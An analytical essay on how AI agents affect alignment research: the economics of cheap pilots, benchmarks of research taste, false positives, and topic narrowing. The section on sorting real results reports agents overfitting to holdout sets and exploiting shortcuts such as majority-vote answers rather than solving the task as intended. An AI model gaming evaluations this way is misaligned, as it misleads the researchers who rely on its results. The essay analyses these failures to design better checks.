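AI agents have made many experiments much cheaper, but a team still has to decide which ideas to test and which results to believe. The formula from the worked model shows how much this matters. Suppose agents cut a pilot from two weeks to one working day, or 0.2 weeks, while the project that follows takes as long as before. With *n* pilots of informativeness *r*, the expected payoff for the year becomes

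(52 − 0.2*n*)/52 × (1 + *r* · *m*(*n*))

where *m*(*n*) is again the expected lead of the best of *n* ideas over the average, in standard deviations.

| Length of each pilot | Informativeness, *r* | Best number of pilots | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 4 | 1.28 |
| One day | 0.8 | about 30 | 2.33 |
| One day | 0.5 | about 25 | 1.79 |
| One day | 0.2 | about 16 | 1.27 |

If the quick pilots are as informative as the slow ones were, the payoff rises from 1.28 to 1.79. About two fifths of that gain comes from time saved on the first four pilots, and the rest comes from pilots the team couldn't run before. But if informativeness falls to 0.2, the team runs 16 pilots instead of four and ends up no better off.

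An *r* of 0.2 is quite possible. If random noise is the only source of error, stopping a two-week pilot with an *r* of 0.5 after one day lowers its *r* to about 0.18. To avoid that drop, agents have to gather roughly two weeks' worth of evidence in that day. They can do this when a program scores the results, but it is much less clear that they can when someone has to interpret them.

The formula counts all of the team's time. If a person needs a day to understand each pilot's results, making the agents faster won't shorten that day. If the person needs two days, the best number of pilots falls to about 15 and the payoff to 1.65. So the gain from faster agents depends on whether choosing ideas and checking results become faster too.

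### Judging proposals on paper

A team with a hundred ideas would save the most time by ranking them before running any experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can do this for alignment research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety projects, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

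The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident, and the model had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and most of the other models did about as well as chance.

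The human figure comes from the easiest cases. Across all the judgements researchers made before discussion, Baig and colleagues found that two researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 49%. Discussion helped only when a researcher was strongly confident, and agreement then reached 68%. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion, so they might do better with an afternoon. Still, the low agreement fits Perez's experience that, for many ideas, people can't have a useful discussion until someone has run a first experiment.

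An agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how informative the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve and two people agree on a share *P* of pairs, their scores have a correlation of sin(π(*P* − ½)), which is about 0.09 for 53%. If both scores are independent, noisy readings of a proposal's true value, each correlates with that value at about 0.3, the square root of 0.09. The study made only 370 such comparisons, many of them overlapping, so the true correlation with value could easily be zero or 0.5.

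The difference matters because reading is quick. At 0.3, a team that spent ten hours reading 100 proposals and chose the best would expect a payoff of about 1.75 before running any pilots, while at zero those ten hours would be wasted. The estimate also assumes that researchers don't share mistaken opinions, since shared mistakes would make them agree without being right.

Baig and colleagues examined the recorded discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A pilot can settle some of the disagreements about facts, but not disagreements about how much importance should count against the chance of success.

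Some of Fable 5's errors look easy to fix. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. The models' explanations suggest that on those 18 pairs they favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. But with only 92 pairs in total, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

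### Experimenting on a problem that someone else chose

Models do far better when the problem is already set. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight machine-learning tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor and up to 120 hours in total.

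The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and were paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing the best expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier would be 2.

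Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months, so most of the recent progress is in reaching a good result sooner.

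The two tests probably give different results because they measure different skills. Newer models in TasteVal don't explain the gap, since Claude Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but about as efficient as the best expert on four of TasteVal's tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12. On TASTE, a model has to say which project is worth doing without any feedback, and the right answer is another person's opinion. Somebody has already chosen the problem in TasteVal, and a model that tries a poor experiment sees the bad score within hours and can try something else.

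Political science shows a similar split. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist James Snyder. The graders preferred the research designs of nearly all the leading models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but often found the models' questions less valuable than his. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that "quality" in a research question may not be defined well enough for a model to learn.

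One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at optimising a metric, which is only part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this, noting that their tasks have clean, quick scores, which leading research usually lacks, and that the test doesn't cover choosing problems. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the stronger ones combined published methods, some changed a method substantially, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks and the 40-hour limit may be partly responsible.

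They tested the objection more directly by hiding the metric on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts in the comparison could see the metric, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against people under equal conditions. Without the metric, the models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

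The objection is right that TasteVal can't show whether agents would choose good alignment projects. But much of running a pilot is answering a fixed question with as little computing as possible, and TasteVal is good evidence that agents can now do that as well as specialists. TasteVal doesn't show how much we can learn from the answer about the value of the full project, which is what *r* measures.

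### Sorting real results from lucky ones

A researcher who tests five useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 23% chance of being fooled at least once. AI agents that test hundreds of useless methods are almost certain to be fooled many times. Suppose agents test 400 training methods on one set of questions, and ten of the methods work. If each working method has an 80% chance of passing and each useless one still has a 5% chance, about 8 working methods and 20 useless ones will pass on average.

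| | Methods that work | Methods that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 10 | 390 |
| Pass the first test | 8 | about 20 |
| Also pass a test on fresh data | about 6 | about 1 |

After the first test, about seven in ten of the apparent successes are false. A second test on fresh questions removes nearly all of them, because passing once by luck doesn't make a method more likely to pass by luck again. It also rejects one or two of the good methods. The team needs to run the second test on only 28 methods, so it adds little work.

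Checking results on a second set works only while that set stays fresh. If agents see their scores on it and revise their methods, it becomes part of the search and the false successes return. In the April study of weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions prevented cheating only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser cap, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully.

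Testing on fresh data also can't reveal a shortcut that works on every sample from the same source. On the mathematics task, one of Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the programming task, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Either shortcut would have done well on new questions collected in the same way. To catch such shortcuts, researchers need a test built differently or someone to read what the method does.

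To guard against luck, the best human experts in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A team could correct this weakness by requiring reruns, which add little time when a pilot takes half an hour.

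### What is left for people to do

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding data, models and measures on which agents can improve steadily without overfitting their methods to the test. Their own study supports this. They excluded mathematics and programming from the agents' main search because agents had found ways to solve those tasks without using the weak teacher.

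Good evaluations take a lot of work. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each of their tasks, which also had to withstand attempts by people and agents to break them. But in the worked model, a team running one-day pilots could spend up to about 13 weeks of the year on an evaluation that raised *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 and still do better than without it. That time would be very well spent if the team's agents could reuse the evaluation hundreds of times, but not if the team ran only four pilots.

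Some alignment research cannot be evaluated this way. Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research, empirical research that resembles normal science, and tasks where the only question is whether a number went up, which are the easiest to check. TasteVal and both of Anthropic's agent studies used tasks of this last kind. The agents that failed at the two open-ended questions were attempting something closer to normal science.

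He also points out that people rarely judge research by its content alone. They trust a colleague's result partly because they have good evidence that the colleague tried to get it right. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they need to check more of the work. A result from an agent may therefore take longer to check than the same result from a person, at least until researchers have a record of when the agent is reliable.

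Carlsmith still hopes that agents will help with the work that is hard to check. He would have them first do a large amount of checkable work, including experiments on how people can supervise AI systems, and use the findings to check the rest. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about errors that nobody notices. Anthropic cites that worry as a reason to begin with failures that a benchmark can score, so that a bad method can't pass because a person misjudged it. This lowers one risk, but people must still decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

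Some researchers conclude from this that teams should try many more ideas, because each trial takes so few resources. Others conclude that people should move to deep, vague problems and leave the well-specified ones to agents. Wen and colleagues take the second view, arguing that every hour someone spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the "vaguer, riskier bets ...".

A team can explore many ideas and still do a deep project. In the worked model, shortening pilots to one day lets a team test 25 ideas in five weeks instead of four ideas in eight weeks, which leaves 47 weeks for its main project instead of 44. The case for breadth is weaker if agents speed up the main project as much as the pilots. If a year's project takes five weeks and a pilot takes a day, the best number of pilots per project goes back to about four, and the team finishes more projects.

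Faster execution also weakens part of the case for long projects. Some ideas were impossible to test in two weeks because of the setup work, which agents reduce if they can read a literature and build tools in a day. Agents don't help in the same way when nobody knows how to pose the question. Hubinger spent a week thinking about which behaviour to demonstrate before the sleeper agents project, and that kind of thinking may now take longer than the experiments.

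Whether people move to the vaguer problems depends on how they spend the time they save. A team of five agents can try 150 methods in two days, and reading about each for ten minutes would take a person 25 hours. Someone who tries to keep up with several such teams will have little time left for a hard problem of their own. Watching scores rise every day is also more rewarding than working on a question that may go nowhere for months.

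### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

The large study that found faster careers for scientists who use AI, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, also measured how the range of topics changed. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined papers from six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, and report that about 311,000 of them used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far batches of papers spread.

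Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the range narrowed in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists who built on those papers also engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers to areas that already have plenty of data. If the same happens in alignment research, agents will draw people to failures that already have benchmarks, such as jailbreaks, and away from those that nobody can yet measure.

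However, the narrowing is small, and most of the papers used older machine-learning methods rather than language models or agents. The study also excluded computer science. Papers that use AI may lie closer together on the map partly because their abstracts describe similar techniques.

A tool can also broaden research by supplying what a neglected topic lacked. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gave biologists predicted structures for proteins whose structures nobody had worked out in the laboratory. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but found no such shift yet in early drug development. An agent that could build a decent test for a neglected alignment failure might likewise increase research on that failure, but one that only improves scores on existing tests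 probably won't.

The evidence of narrowing is clearer when models choose the topics themselves. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the same earlier papers that human researchers had built on and found that the models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents read the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, which they compared with papers researchers published in 2026. On average, the agents' ideas matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. Even with populations up to 17 times larger, the results levelled off far below the human level.

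Matching what people later published is an odd test of judgement, because an excellent proposal might be one nobody else had thought of. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals without knowing their source. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. This makes it less likely that the agents had found opportunities people missed, though experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas. Several of the six models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

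Assigning topics made the proposals more varied. Without direction, proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on machine-learning systems scored 17% for variety of ideas, compared with 85% for human papers. When agents received different topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, the score rose to 53%. But their ideas still matched the human papers only about a sixth as well as those papers matched one another. A team can get more varied proposals by assigning topics, as Wen and colleagues did, but the proposed projects may still be weak.

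### What computing still limits

The cheapest pilots cost so little partly because they use small models. In Anthropic's August study, a pilot cost about $6 plus half an hour on one processor, or roughly $7.25 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn paid for computing. Projects for Anthropic's research fellows have a computing budget of $15,000 a month for four months. That $60,000 would pay for more than 8,000 of the small pilots, but perhaps only a few experiments on a very large model.

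A team usually needs some of those larger experiments, since a method that works on a small model may do nothing for a big one. Wen and colleagues tried the method from April on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no measurable gain. A team may therefore be able to test hundreds of ideas on small models and still have to pick two or three for the expensive test on a large one. It would then be choosing much as a team chooses among two-week pilots, except with better evidence about the small models and perhaps none about the large one.

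Models can avoid some of the cost of experiments by reasoning more and running fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and rules for ending an experiment early. It appeared to use computing 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53% higher total cost, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may not have helped. A model can also skip experiments whose results it can predict well. In a separate test, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments, and the best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of assuming the last score would repeat and the maximum that random noise allows.

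More processors help broad searches more than deep ones. A team with a hundred processors can run a hundred pilots at once, but those processors may hardly shorten a project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten such experiments of four days each take 40 days, however many other experiments the team runs at the same time.
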